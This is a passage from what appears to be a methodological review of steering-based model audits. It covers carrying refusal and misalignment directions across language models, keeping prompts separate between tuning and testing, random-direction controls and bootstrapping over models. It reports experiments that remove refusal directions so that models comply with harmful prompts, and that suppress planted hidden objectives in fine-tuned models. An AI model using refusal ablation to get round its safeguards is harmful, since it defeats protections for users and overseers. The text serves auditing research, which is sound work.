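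The score also doesn't predict which pairs of models will work. Among refusal pairs using the map fitted on ordinary questions, its correlation with recovery was −0.05. This is unsurprising because the target affects the score only through the choice of λ, so a target with a damaged or unusual refusal mechanism would get nearly the same score as any other. An auditor can use the score to check whether the attachment text is adequate for a given direction, but not whether the target resembles the source.

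A second measure does depend on the target. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations on ordinary prompts with the map's predictions and recorded how much the target's next-token predictions changed. For each target, they picked the source that caused the smallest change. Choosing sources this way raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67% without any task prompts. The best source in hindsight gave 80%.

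Neutral text also needs variety. Maps fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that domain, but on the other eight domains they did much worse than guessing each domain's average. Even maps fitted on eight domains did worse than that guess on the ninth.

### Missing coverage or a leaked answer

On the coverage account, the added prompts filled a gap left by the ordinary questions, and the rise from 54% to 102% would mean the two models corresponded all along. But the added prompts also supply the target's own response to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The map may therefore have rebuilt the target's refusal direction from that contrast, using little information from the source.

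The two explanations are hard to separate in a linear map because the prompts that vary along the source's refusal direction also reveal the target's. The carried direction combines the target's activations according to the weighted-sum formula. When the fit includes task prompts, the harmful ones tend to get positive weights and the harmless ones negative weights. The result is close to what an auditor would compute from labelled prompts in the target, because the source direction has in effect supplied the labels.

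For refusal, the target's activations on the unlabelled prompts already reveal the direction. Armstrong and colleagues took the axis along which the target's activations on the 512 task prompts varied most, and used the categories only to decide which end was which. This axis alone recovered 97%. Leaving out the labels therefore does little to hide the direction when the category is the main difference between the prompts.

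The researchers accept that transferring the refusal direction between models saves no labelling, but they argue that its success shows the mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% figure is weak support for this because, although both models must separate harmful from harmless requests, the fit could have supplied most of the rest.

The case is better for the other two tools, where the source contributed something that the target's unlabelled activations did not make obvious. On ARC, the target's main axis of variation recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. For sentiment, a probe based on that axis was 22 points less accurate than the target's own probe, while the carried probe was as accurate as the target's own.

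Several controls narrow down the explanation for refusal:

- **Separate prompts for fitting and testing.** Armstrong and colleagues kept the two sets apart, so the map cannot have benefited from the particular requests in the test.
- **Prompts from other datasets.** They replaced the task prompts with harmful prompts from BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Dolly, and recovery was still 88%. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on the wording or origin of the test prompts. But these prompts have the same contrast between harmful and harmless, so the map could still have rebuilt the direction from it.
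- **Random source directions through the same map.** The researchers carried random directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions, where they had no effect. The task-prompt map is the one that needs this check, since Bosco and Srinivasan found their high cosines with maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Mismatched prompt pairs.** An auditor can fit the map on source and target activations from different prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan did this, the carried direction's cosine with the target's own fell from 0.95 to 0.17. In a similar test with a rotation, the carried probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 33% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

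The missing check on random directions could matter. On average, the targets' own refusal directions raised the refusal rate from 2% to 66% at a strength of 0.4, and to 27% at half that strength. At the same strength, a random direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the refusal direction moves the model about half as far along it. If it pointed the right way, it might recover roughly 25 of the 64 percentage points, or 39% of the effect.

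Mismatched pairs show that correct pairing matters, but a complete shuffle also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones. This destroys both the contrast between the categories and every finer correspondence, so a shuffled map should fail whether the original map depends on the contrast or on the finer correspondences. Armstrong and colleagues report only how well their shuffled maps fit, not how much of the refusal effect those maps recover.

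A better test, which the study does not include, would shuffle the added prompts within each category, pairing each harmful prompt in the source with a different harmful prompt in the target. This would keep the contrast but break the match between individual requests. If recovery stayed near 102%, the contrast alone would be enough to explain the rise. If it fell back towards 54%, the match between individual requests would matter.

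Until someone runs that experiment, 54% is the safer estimate of how well a refusal direction carries over to a target when the fit excludes its response to harmful requests. That figure may be too low, since ridge regression shrinks whatever the ordinary questions cover poorly. An auditor who claims that a direction transfers should report results both with and without task prompts.

### How neuroscientists align a left-out brain

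Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because people's brains encode the same information in different fine-scale patterns of activity. Hyperalignment fits a transformation for each person, usually close to a rotation, that maps their activity into a common space. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) review the method in *Hyperalignment* and require that the test data play no role in calculating the transformations.

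Researchers usually record people watching a film, fit the transformations on one part of the recording, and test them on another part or on a different experiment. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* describes transformations fitted on responses to a film and tested on separate scans, where a classifier had to identify which of 18 tasks a person was doing. *Endogenous variation in ventromedial prefrontal cortex state dynamics during naturalistic viewing* describes transformations fitted on one episode and applied to another.

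Some studies also leave a person out when building the common space, as an audit leaves its target out of the panel. In *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, the researchers built the space from nine participants, mapped a tenth into it, and tested a classifier trained on the nine. The tenth participant still had to provide recordings for the mapping.

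Haxby and colleagues report that transformations fitted on films work across a variety of experiments. Those fitted on a controlled experiment with few stimuli may be good enough for that experiment but generalise poorly, like the maps fitted on mathematics problems. Methods that mostly preserve distances between activity patterns tend to generalise better to new data, although relaxing the rotation slightly improved results.

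The neuroscientists' rule is less strict than the first row of the table at the start of this section. It lets researchers use a film with many faces to align people for a test of responses to faces, as long as the test recordings are separate. Armstrong and colleagues' task prompts meet this standard because none of them appear in the test. The rule suits studies of whether people share information. But an auditor who claims that a direction found elsewhere controls a new model also has to rule out that the attachment supplied the direction.

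To avoid giving away the answer, the auditor can choose a broad attachment corpus before deciding which behaviour to audit. The auditor can then calculate each coordinate's coverage score, treating the panel's code as the source. If the score is low, a failed steering test may be due to the attachment text rather than the target. The auditor can either report that coordinate as poorly covered, or add prompts for it and no longer describe the attachment as neutral.

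## Choosing coordinates, layer and strength before the test prompts are used

An attached target has a direction for every coordinate in the atlas, or 65,536 directions in Wu and Che's case. Before the test, the auditor has to decide which directions to use, how many to combine, which layer to steer at, how strongly to steer, how to score the answers, and how many prompts to test. An auditor who makes any of these decisions while looking at results on the test prompts is adapting the audit to those prompts.

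### What each choice may draw on

An auditor who claims only that a coordinate controls the target model can choose the coordinate, layer and strength on the target itself. If the claim also covers other models, the auditor must make these choices mostly on the panel. In both cases, the test must not include any prompts used to make the choices.

| Choice | Data for a claim about this model | Data for a claim about other models too |
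|---|---|---|
| Which coordinates | Discovery prompts, on the panel or the target | Discovery prompts, on the panel only |
| How many to combine | Tuning prompts, on the target | Tuning prompts, on the panel |
| Layer | Neutral text or tuning prompts, on the target | Tuning prompts on the panel, or the target decoder's fit on neutral text |
| Strength and token positions | Tuning prompts, on the target | A rule chosen on the panel |
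| Scoring rule | Answers to tuning prompts | The panel's answers, and the target's answers without steering |
| Number of test prompts | Spread of results on the tuning prompts | The same, on the panel |

The auditor needs a rule for setting the strength because directions and activations differ in length between models, so adding five times a direction may overwhelm one model and hardly affect another. The auditor can steer at the level the coordinate reaches when it is strongly active, as Ognev and colleagues did. Applying this rule to a new target requires only the panel's code and the target decoder, so the auditor never has to try out strengths on the target.

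Using the atlas largely fixes the layer in advance, because Wu and Che took activations 60% of the way through each model. They say they chose this layer for the quality of reconstruction and interpretability in pilot runs. Neither criterion uses the steering results, so the choice is unlikely to have inflated them.

The scoring rule is easier to overlook. Suppose an auditor counts refusals with a list of phrases and notices during the test that the steered model often writes "I'd rather not". Adding that phrase to the list raises the measured refusal rate under steering. The unsteered answers might contain other missing phrases, but the auditor had less reason to look for them. An auditor who tests 50 prompts and adds another 50 only if the result is disappointing also gets an extra chance to succeed by luck.

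### Separating the prompts

The auditor needs separate sets of prompts for discovery, tuning and testing. Splitting the prompts at random would leave near-copies in different sets. For example, a collection of harmful requests might include one for a phishing email to bank customers and another for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords. If the auditor uses the first to help choose the coordinate and the second to test it, the test prompt is barely new.

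In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. They kept all answers to the same question on one side of the train-test split, so no probe was tested on a question it had been trained on. This split supports a claim about new questions from TruthfulQA, but not about questions in general. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. The probe for Qwen2-7B reached 0.90 on TruthfulQA but averaged 0.66 on three other datasets. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.93 and 0.39.

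Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the averages to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and 0.81 for Mistral-7B. These probes only read activations, so steering directions may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to draw discovery prompts from several sources and to reserve at least one for the test.

A full procedure could look like this:

1. Group prompts that share a template, a source or a topic, and assign whole groups at random to discovery, tuning or test.
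2. Rank the coordinates on the discovery prompts and keep a short list.
3. Use the tuning prompts to choose the number of coordinates, the layer and the strength, and to correct the scoring rule.
4. Write down these settings, the control directions, the number of test prompts and the result that would count as a failure.
5. Run the test once and report the result, whatever it is.

With 400 requests in 40 groups, the auditor might use 15 groups for discovery, 5 for tuning and 20 for the test. Tuning needs few prompts because it compares perhaps a dozen settings. If the test fails, the auditor may return to discovery, but needs new test prompts for the next attempt and should report both attempts.

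How to form the groups depends on the claim. If requests about hacking appear in all three sets, a coordinate that affects only those requests can pass the test, but it will fail if the test set contains only other topics. Grouping by template is enough for a claim about new requests on familiar topics, while a claim about refusal in general requires holding out whole topics for the test.

### Where the atlas paper reuses prompts

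Wu and Che's refusal experiment used the same 100 harmful requests for the ranking and the test, but the ranking limits the effect of this overlap by comparing a refusing and a compliant opening to the same request. A language model's activations on each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations on the request are the same in both versions and cancel out. A coordinate that fires on the word "bomb" therefore doesn't rank higher just because the word appears in a request. The ranking depends only on activations on the opening's tokens, which the request affects indirectly.

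The top coordinates are therefore probably related to refusing in general, and would probably raise refusals on other harmful requests too, though the size of the increase is less certain. Wu and Che do not report the multiple they used for steering or how they chose it, and they mention no other harmful prompts on which they could have tuned it. If they tried several multiples and kept the one that produced the most refusals, the gains of 30 percentage points on Mistral and 24 on Qwen would be partly due to luck.

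The number of coordinates is less of a worry, because they tested one, five and ten and reported all three results. Even if the three settings had the same true effect and independent errors, the largest measured effect would on average exceed the true effect by only about 4 points on Mistral.

The ranking also favours coordinates that distinguish refusing openings, which often contain the stock refusal phrases that the scorer checks for. Steering might therefore only make the model more likely to write those phrases. But the same steering never produced them on the 100 benign prompts, which counts against this explanation.

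AdvBench contains several hundred requests besides these 100, so Wu and Che could have ranked the coordinates on those. Because the ranking and test requests overlap, the size of the effect on new requests is uncertain, but the overlap doesn't undermine the finding that steering changed two held-out models' answers to these requests.

#### The political prompts

For the political audit of Qwen, Wu and Che fixed the direction before they scored any steered answers, so they could not have adjusted it to improve the scores. But the 20 prompts used for each score may have been among the 96 political prompts they used to choose the direction. They call the scored prompts "curated audit subsets", which might mean subsets of the 96, although they list the two sets separately among the material they withhold. Readers cannot check for overlap because Wu and Che withhold both sets to avoid spreading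 prompts that elicit sensitive content. They could report how many prompts the sets share without revealing any of them.

The prompts were "curated" and both measures started at 1.00, so the prompts may have been chosen for their extreme starting rates. Such a choice can produce a fall without any intervention, like the rise in neurons that began low by chance. It can explain almost none of the result here, because with 50 answers per prompt, a prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.64 would produce 50 refusals out of 50 about twice in ten billion attempts. The fall from 1.00 to 0.64 is therefore a real change on those prompts. If the prompts overlap with the 96, it is uncertain how large the change would be on other political questions.

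#### The planted objectives

Wu and Che reused prompts most heavily with the planted objectives, where they used the same audit prompts to train the residual dictionary, weight its coordinates, find the necessary strength and measure the suppression. More than half of the suppression appeared between multiples of −14 and −15, so a strength that is just sufficient for one set of prompts might fail on another.

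Each of their three runs used its own set of prompts, so they could have checked this by choosing the direction and strength on one set and testing them on another. Their template for audit reports has the same gap. It includes the audit corpus, the coordinates and the effect of intervening, but not which prompts the auditor used to choose the coordinates and which to test them.

### How much reuse has cost

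Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt reuse directly in *RAS*. RAS is a score for how far a fine-tuned model has moved from the original model's tendency to refuse. To compute it, they subtract the original model's average activation on 11 harmless requests from its average on 11 harmful ones, which gives a refusal direction. They then measure the cosine between this direction and a model's activations on harmful requests, averaged over several layers.

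The main experiments use the same harmful requests to define the direction and to score models. To see whether this matters, Huang and colleagues defined a direction from each of five prompt sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored each direction on all five sets. Harmful requests scored 0.3506 on average when they came from the set that defined the direction and 0.3342 when they came from another set, a gap of about 5%. Each set has the same weight in both averages, so a set that scores high with every direction raises both equally.

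Huang and colleagues also scored jailbreak versions of the requests, which add a pretext such as a role-play. These versions were not used to define the direction, but each one repeats a request that was. The averages were 0.2463 and 0.2400, so the jailbreak versions had a smaller advantage than the original requests. Some individual scores were higher across sets than within one. They caution that their averages do not rule out bias from reuse.

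An audit that chooses among candidates from an atlas could have a much larger gap than Huang and colleagues found, since they had no candidates to choose between. Their formula produces a single direction, and its harmful average covers 11 requests, so anything peculiar to one request enters the direction at one-eleventh strength and slightly raises that request's own score. With 110 requests, it would enter at a tenth of that strength.

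An auditor who keeps the best of an atlas's thousands of coordinates is selecting partly for luck, as in the earlier illustration. The gap in RAS also concerns activations in a single unmodified model. Nobody steered the model, so the gap can't be converted into a number of refusals.

Searching over a few similar options may bias the results only slightly. Cho and colleagues had to choose a layer and a number of dimensions for each probe, and checked whether this inflated their results by using nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings on an inner split of the training questions and measures performance on the outer test questions. They found a bias in AUC of 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. Choosing the best settings on the test data should bias the results in only one direction, so at least one of these differences must have another cause. Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers,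 and neighbouring layers tend to contain similar information, so chance can add little to the best layer's score.

### A frozen protocol

Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed almost every choice in *What Would Falsify It?* before looking at the test data. The study tests whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each item is a multiple-choice question preceded by a sentence stating that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the cause is known.

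Eftekharizadeh then looked for directions that record which option the expert named and edited the activations along them to see whether the explanation changed. The study has no panel, but its author faced the same choices as an auditor who has just attached a target.

The protocol divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the test. A hash, a fixed scrambling of each question's identifier, determined the assignment, so nobody could decide which questions went where. The other choices were as follows:

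- **Layer.** This is the only setting of the method that differs between models. On 40 development questions, Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where directions fitted on some questions best predicted the activation differences in others. The effect of intervening played no part in the choice.
- **Strength.** There was none to choose. One intervention deletes the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaces it with the value it takes when the expert names a different option.
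- **Number of questions.** The first model needed 154 usable questions. One in eight had proved unusable in development, which meant starting with 176, and Eftekharizadeh rounded this up to 200. If too few proved usable, the protocol required reporting the shortfall without adding more.
- **Access to the test.** The code opens the test questions only on an explicit command, refuses to repeat a completed run, and closes after three runs, which differ only in the random seed for the control directions.

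The protocol let Eftekharizadeh revise the method during development but not after the test, even if the method failed, because trying one method after another until something works is also a search. The first version used one direction for all options. It failed in development, where a single question accounted for 84% of the average, and Eftekharizadeh replaced it before running any intervention with it.

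In Llama-3.2-1B, a fourth model added later, deleting the component had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. On this scale, 1 is the effect of actually changing the option that the expert names. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. Without this larger test, the study would have reported a small effect.

#### What the protocol costs

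Freezing a protocol can also lock in a poor choice. Eftekharizadeh had named the written explanation as the main outcome, but the interventions rarely changed its wording. For the first model, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements in one run were exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh noticed the problem before reading any test results and kept the explanation on record as the main outcome, but based the conclusions on next-token probabilities. A stronger intervention might have changed the text, but Eftekharizadeh refused to increase the strength because that would have been a search over strengths. A larger pilot could have revealed the problem before the protocol was final.

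The rule for choosing the layer also has a drawback, which Eftekharizadeh acknowledges. It selected the second or third layer in every model, where the expert's choice is easy to read because the model has only just processed those words, but the explanation might depend on a later layer. Eftekharizadeh rejected choosing the layer by the effect of intervening because that would bias the test that follows. This bias arises only if the same questions are used for both steps, so an auditor with separate tuning prompts can choose the layer this way and still run an unbiased test.

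Every type of question appears in all three sets, so the split supports claims only about new questions of familiar types. The paper also refers to sections of its protocol without saying where to find a dated copy, so readers have to rely on its account of the order of events. An auditor can remove this doubt by depositing the protocol in a public registry before the test.

Eftekharizadeh used five text patterns to count how often explanations mentioned the expert, and checked them unusually thoroughly. For the first model, 35 of the 41 hits were genuine, and the six false ones all came from one type of question whose own text concerns a specialist. A search of all 8,464 explanations from the four models found eight mentions that the patterns had missed, seven of them because the explanation was cut off at 48 tokens. Auditors can run the same check on tuning prompts. It would be useful for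 Wu and Che's refusal score, which also relies on text patterns and stops after 64 tokens.

#### Reporting every strength

An auditor can also avoid choosing a strength by reporting results across a range fixed in advance. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along its correctness direction at strengths from −5 to 5, and its error rate fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.52. They tested the steering on 617 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which leaves 200 for finding the direction. The paper describes the 617 as held out, but its limitations section says that the causal tests used each dataset's training partition, so it is unclear whether the 617 questions influenced the direction.

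### Cross-fitting when prompts are scarce

Some behaviours have too few prompts to split into three separate sets. If an auditor has only 100 and uses half for discovery, both the ranking and the test become less precise. Cross-fitting avoids this by using each prompt for both ranking and testing, but never to test a choice that the prompt influenced.

With the 100 harmful requests from the refusal experiment, it would work like this:

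1. Divide the requests into five groups of 20, with near-copies in the same group.
2. Set aside the first group and rank the coordinates on the other 80 requests.
3. Steer with the top ten and measure refusals on the 20 requests set aside.
4. Repeat this for the other four groups, and average the results over all 100 requests.

This would have taken Wu and Che very little extra work. They had already computed the coordinates' values for every request, so each new ranking would only have required averaging those values over a different 80 requests. The number of steered answers per setting would have stayed at 100.

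Eftekharizadeh used the same five-part scheme within the test questions, fitting directions on four fifths of them and using those directions to intervene on the remaining fifth. No question contributed to the direction used on it. The method for finding a direction was therefore fixed in advance, but the directions themselves came from the test data.

The five rankings may select different coordinates, in which case the average measures how well the selection method works, not how well any one coordinate does. An auditor who wants to claim that coordinate 60332 controls refusal should check that all five rankings select it. If only two do, the evidence for that coordinate comes from 40 requests.

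Cross-fitting protects only the choices that the auditor repeats within each round. If the auditor tries several strengths on all 100 requests and keeps the best, the strength depends on the requests used to test it, even though the coordinates do not. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the strength within each group of 80 as well, as in Cho and colleagues' nested check. The auditor also has to fix the whole procedure before seeing the combined result, because changing it and running all five rounds again would reuse every prompt.

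## Measuring the effect: controls, number of targets and uncertainty

Separate prompts and frozen settings prevent an auditor from choosing a coordinate because it happened to work in the test. They don't show that an effect has anything to do with the coordinate's meaning, because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and an auditor adds a random vector of length 10. In a space with thousands of dimensions the two are almost at right angles, so the activation turns by about 6 degrees. A random vector of length 100 turns it by 45 degrees. Language models rescale activations, so adding the longer vector shrinks the original activation's contribution to about 71% of its former length, and the model may behave differently simply because of the noise.

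This is a bigger problem when the auditor wants to suppress a behaviour than to produce one, because many kinds of disturbance could stop a model from promoting a dessert but few would make it start promoting one.

### Control directions

To separate the effect of the push from the effect of the direction, the auditor can repeat the intervention with a control direction of the same length:

| Control direction | How to make it | What it means if the control works too |
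|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every entry at random and rescale | A push of this size changes the behaviour in many directions |
| Orthogonal | Draw a random direction and remove its overlap with the tested one | The same, with accidental overlap excluded |
| Wrong-layer | Compute the direction at another layer and apply it here | The choice of layer doesn't matter, or both layers represent the concept alike |
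| Wrong-source | Use a direction from a different source model | The choice of source doesn't matter, or both sources contain the concept |

The first two controls are almost the same, because a random direction is already almost at right angles to the tested one and removing the overlap hardly changes it. Both may also be too easy to beat. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that activations vary along only about 18 to 24 dimensions, so a random direction mostly points where activations vary little, and it may have little effect on later layers. In an atlas audit, a harder control would be ten other coordinates with target directions of similar length, since these have real meanings other than the one the auditor claims.

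Random directions are weaker controls for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, the component removed along a random direction is only about 1.6% as long as the activation, so the intervention is very small. Armstrong and colleagues found that it had no effect on refusals, but they also used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. When they removed a carried refusal direction, Llama Guard 3 flagged 33% to 54% of answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, depending on the map. It flagged 53% when they removed the target's own direction, and 6% to 8% when they removed a random direction or did not intervene. The models had therefore begun to comply, rather than only avoiding stock refusal phrases.

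Refusal counts alone can mislead. Removing Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction eliminated its refusals but made every answer repetitive, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded the model from the ablation average.

### What benign prompts test

Wu and Che report no steering experiments that use a random, orthogonal or wrong-layer direction as a control. Their controls are benign prompts, prompts from unrelated domains, and a run in which they intervene only while the model reads the prompt, which tests the timing of the intervention rather than the choice of direction.

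Benign prompts test whether an intervention produces the behaviour on all kinds of prompts. With no refusals in 100 benign prompts, the true refusal rate on similar prompts is probably below 3%. But a random direction might also pass this test. Mistral refuses 28% of the harmful requests without steering and may be close to refusing many of the others, so a general disturbance could make it refuse those without affecting its answers to recipe questions.

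The lack of a random-direction control is a moderate concern for the refusal experiment, because steering had to produce refusals and random directions almost never did so in Armstrong and colleagues' study. However, that study used harmless prompts, on which models are further from refusing. The concern is greater for the planted objectives and the political framing, where Wu and Che suppressed a behaviour. The planted objectives almost vanished between multiples of −14 and −15, but this might also happen if steering at that strength disrupted the model's ordinary processing. Repeating the run at −16 with a random direction of equal length would test this.

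### Misalignment directions in four model families

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how much control directions can change a conclusion. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour on unrelated tasks after narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code. Syed fine-tuned four small models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed then measured code spillover by counting how many answers to 115 prompts contained code or code-like text. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 in the fine-tuned models.

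This is an imperfect measure of misalignment. The fine-tuned models also wrote code in reply to 5 to 7 of the 15 harmless questions, so the measure may partly reflect a habit of writing code.

For each model, Syed subtracted the original's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned version's. Steering against the resulting direction in the same model lowered the count by 21 to 51. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal directions of the same length lowered it by at most 2. Gemma was borderline, since one random direction reached half the effect and three others did not.

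Syed then used ridge regression to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve carried directions lowered the count by 13 to 46, and the other six lowered it by at most 1. To count as specific, a direction had to beat every control by more than two to one. None of the six did:

| Source and target | Answers with code before and after steering | Controls that reached half the effect |
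|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70, 27 | Random, wrong-layer or wrong-source |
| Qwen to Llama | 79, 33 | All three |
| Gemma to Llama | 79, 56 | All three |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55, 30 | Random, orthogonal |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55, 35 | All three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82, 69 | All three |

Syed used the same 115 prompts to find the directions, fit the maps, choose the strength and measure the effect. This reuse should favour the real directions over the controls, which makes the failures more convincing.

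However, a direction can fail this rule and still do better than its controls. For Qwen to Llama, the direction lowered the count by 46 but would fail if a control lowered it by 23. Syed describes the effects as comparable but lists only passes and failures for the controls. Reporting the difference between the tested direction and the average control, with an interval, would be more informative.

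Some failures may also be due to noise. Without steering, the fine-tuned Llama produced code in 72 answers in one run and 83 in another. For Ministral to Llama, a control had to lower the count by only 7 to reach half the effect, so variation between runs could have caused a drop that large. Noise is a much less likely explanation for Qwen to Llama.

The results also depend on which random direction the auditor draws. For Gemma to Qwen, the random control reached half the effect and the orthogonal one did not, although they are nearly the same kind of direction. An auditor should therefore draw many random directions. With 19 draws, a tested direction that is no better than a random one has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

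### Why did the 110-pair study find specific transfer?

Armstrong and colleagues also used ridge maps to transfer directions, but their controls recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. They cite Syed's failed controls as earlier evidence but don't explain why the control results differ.

The models are an unlikely explanation because both studies used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, although Syed fine-tuned them first. The experiments differ in several other ways.

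In Llama, random directions lowered spillover by at most 2 answers when scaled to the length of Llama's own direction, and by at least 23 when scaled to the length of the direction carried from Qwen. The most likely reason is that the carried direction was longer. Syed gave the controls the same length as the carried direction, but did not match that length to the target's own direction, and does not report either length. Armstrong and colleagues gave the target's own, carried and control directions the same length in each target. Of five strengths, they used the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless prompts.

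**Layer and token positions.** Syed intervened at the last layer, apparently only on the last token of the prompt. The model uses that output only to predict the first token of the answer, so the intervention can affect the rest only through that token. If a fine-tuned model tends to open with code and then continue in code, any intervention that changes the opening might stop it from writing code. Armstrong and colleagues steered at every token, usually halfway through the model, so many layers processed the change before the model chose a token.

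Syed tried to remove a habit, while Armstrong and colleagues mainly tested whether a direction could produce refusals. A general disturbance is more likely to remove a habit than to produce refusals.

Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts with a fixed penalty. Armstrong and colleagues used at least 5,400 prompts for their main maps and chose the penalty by measuring the error on prompts left out of the fit. A poor map could explain why the directions Syed carried across with the maps had little advantage over random ones, but not why the random ones worked so well.

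One could test these explanations separately by rerunning Syed's experiment with every direction scaled to the length of the target's own direction, first at the last layer and then halfway through the model. If the random directions stopped working at the last layer, the size of the push would explain most of the difference. Until someone runs this test, Syed's result is good evidence that a large cross-model effect can be unspecific, but not that carried directions generally have unspecific effects.

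### Prompts, training runs and models

Control directions can show that an effect is specific in the models tested. To claim that the effect extends to other models, the auditor needs to know how much it varies between models, which testing more prompts on the same target can't show.

Wu and Che's steering raised the refusal rate by 0.30 on Mistral and 0.24 on Qwen, with 100 requests each. For rates p₀ before and p₁ after steering on n requests, the usual 95% margin for the rise is:

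1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

This gives 0.13 for Mistral and 0.09 for Qwen. The formula assumes different requests before and after, so with the same requests in both runs, the margin for Mistral could be as small as 0.09. By either calculation, a different sample of 100 requests of the same kind would be unlikely to erase the rise in these two models. These margins don't account for any bias from using the same requests for the ranking.

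For a claim about models in general, the sample size is two. The mean rise is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.042, so the 95% t-interval is:

0.27 ± 12.7 × 0.042/√2, or about −0.11 to 0.65

The multiplier is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96 because two values give a very poor estimate of the spread. The closeness of 0.30 and 0.24 is weak evidence that the spread is small, because sampling noise would typically separate the two measurements by about 0.08 even if both models had the same true rise.

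To predict the effect in the next model, an auditor needs a still wider interval, about −0.39 to 0.93, because a single model can differ from the average. These intervals assume a normal distribution, which is a crude approximation for rates with a ceiling. A simple count leads to much the same conclusion. If steering were equally likely to raise or lower refusals in a new model, both targets would still show a rise one time in four.

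The two results are also not independent, since the two panels share Llama, Gemma and OLMo, and Wu and Che used the same 100 requests for both targets. A peculiarity of these models or requests could raise both figures. If the results had a correlation of 0.5 across different choices of panels and requests, an interval meant to cover those choices should be about 1.7 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

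Repeated training runs do not increase the number of models. Wu and Che report that the shift in Qwen's predictions is more than 15 standard deviations larger outside the panel than inside it. They calculated that standard deviation from three training runs of the atlas, so the figure shows that the gap is not due to chance variation in training, but not how large the gap would be for another model. Likewise, the six runs in which the planted objectives ranked first involve only two base models.

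### Resampling the models

With more targets, the auditor can estimate uncertainty by bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result. The pairs in the 110-pair study are not independent, because each model appears in up to 20 of them. If one model has unusual activations, it affects all of its pairs. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled models:

1. Draw 11 models at random from the original 11, allowing repeats.
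2. Weight each pair by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was drawn.
3. Calculate the weighted average recovery.
4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If a draw contains Llama-3.2-1B twice and Gemma-2-2B three times, the pair counts six times. A pair with a missing model counts zero times. The table compares this method with resampling pairs, for maps fitted on ordinary questions:

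| Carried tool | Average | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, recovery | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| ARC, recovery | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |
| TruthfulQA, recovery | 77% | 73% to 80% | 69% to 85% |
| Sentiment probe, accuracy relative to the target's own | −7.8 points | −10.2 to −5.7 | −13.4 to −2.6 |

Resampling models made the intervals two to three times as wide. For ARC, the wider interval includes zero, which changes the conclusion. Repeating the study with different prompts would not have revealed the problem, at least for refusal, where the averages from five random seeds all fell between 53% and 55%.

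The wider intervals may still be too narrow, because nine of the 11 models come from three families. Resampling whole families would account for this, but with only five families the estimate would be rough.

The bootstrap fails with two targets. Resampling Mistral and Qwen can produce only three averages: 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. The resulting interval, 0.24 to 0.30, looks precise only because no resampled average can fall outside the range of the two original values.

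#### How many targets

The 110-pair study gives a rough idea of how much targets differ. Recovery with ordinary questions depended mostly on the target, and an interval of 37% to 70% from ten targets implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between them. At the strengths used to measure recovery, the targets' own directions raised refusals by about 77 points on average, so this corresponds to a spread of about 0.21 in the refusal rate. If the atlas coordinates vary as much, and 100 prompts give each target a standard error of 0.06, the standard error of the average would be:

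| Targets | Prompts per target | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.07 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while using ten targets with 100 prompts each more than halves it with half as many answers in total.

With this spread and a true average rise of 0.27, an auditor would need about five targets for a t-interval to exclude zero more than half the time. Wu and Che could reach five by training three more atlases and holding out each of their five models in turn. Any two of the panels would share three models, so this would be weaker evidence than five unrelated targets and panels.

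Resampling prompts can show whether the choice of coordinates depends on a few prompts, but not whether the coordinates work in another model. Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search for a circuit on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the results overlap. They define the overlap between two searches as the number of components found by both divided by the number found by at least one, and tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8. An auditor could do the same with the top ten coordinates. Two lists that share nine coordinates have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, while two that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

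### Nine findings in two deepfake detectors

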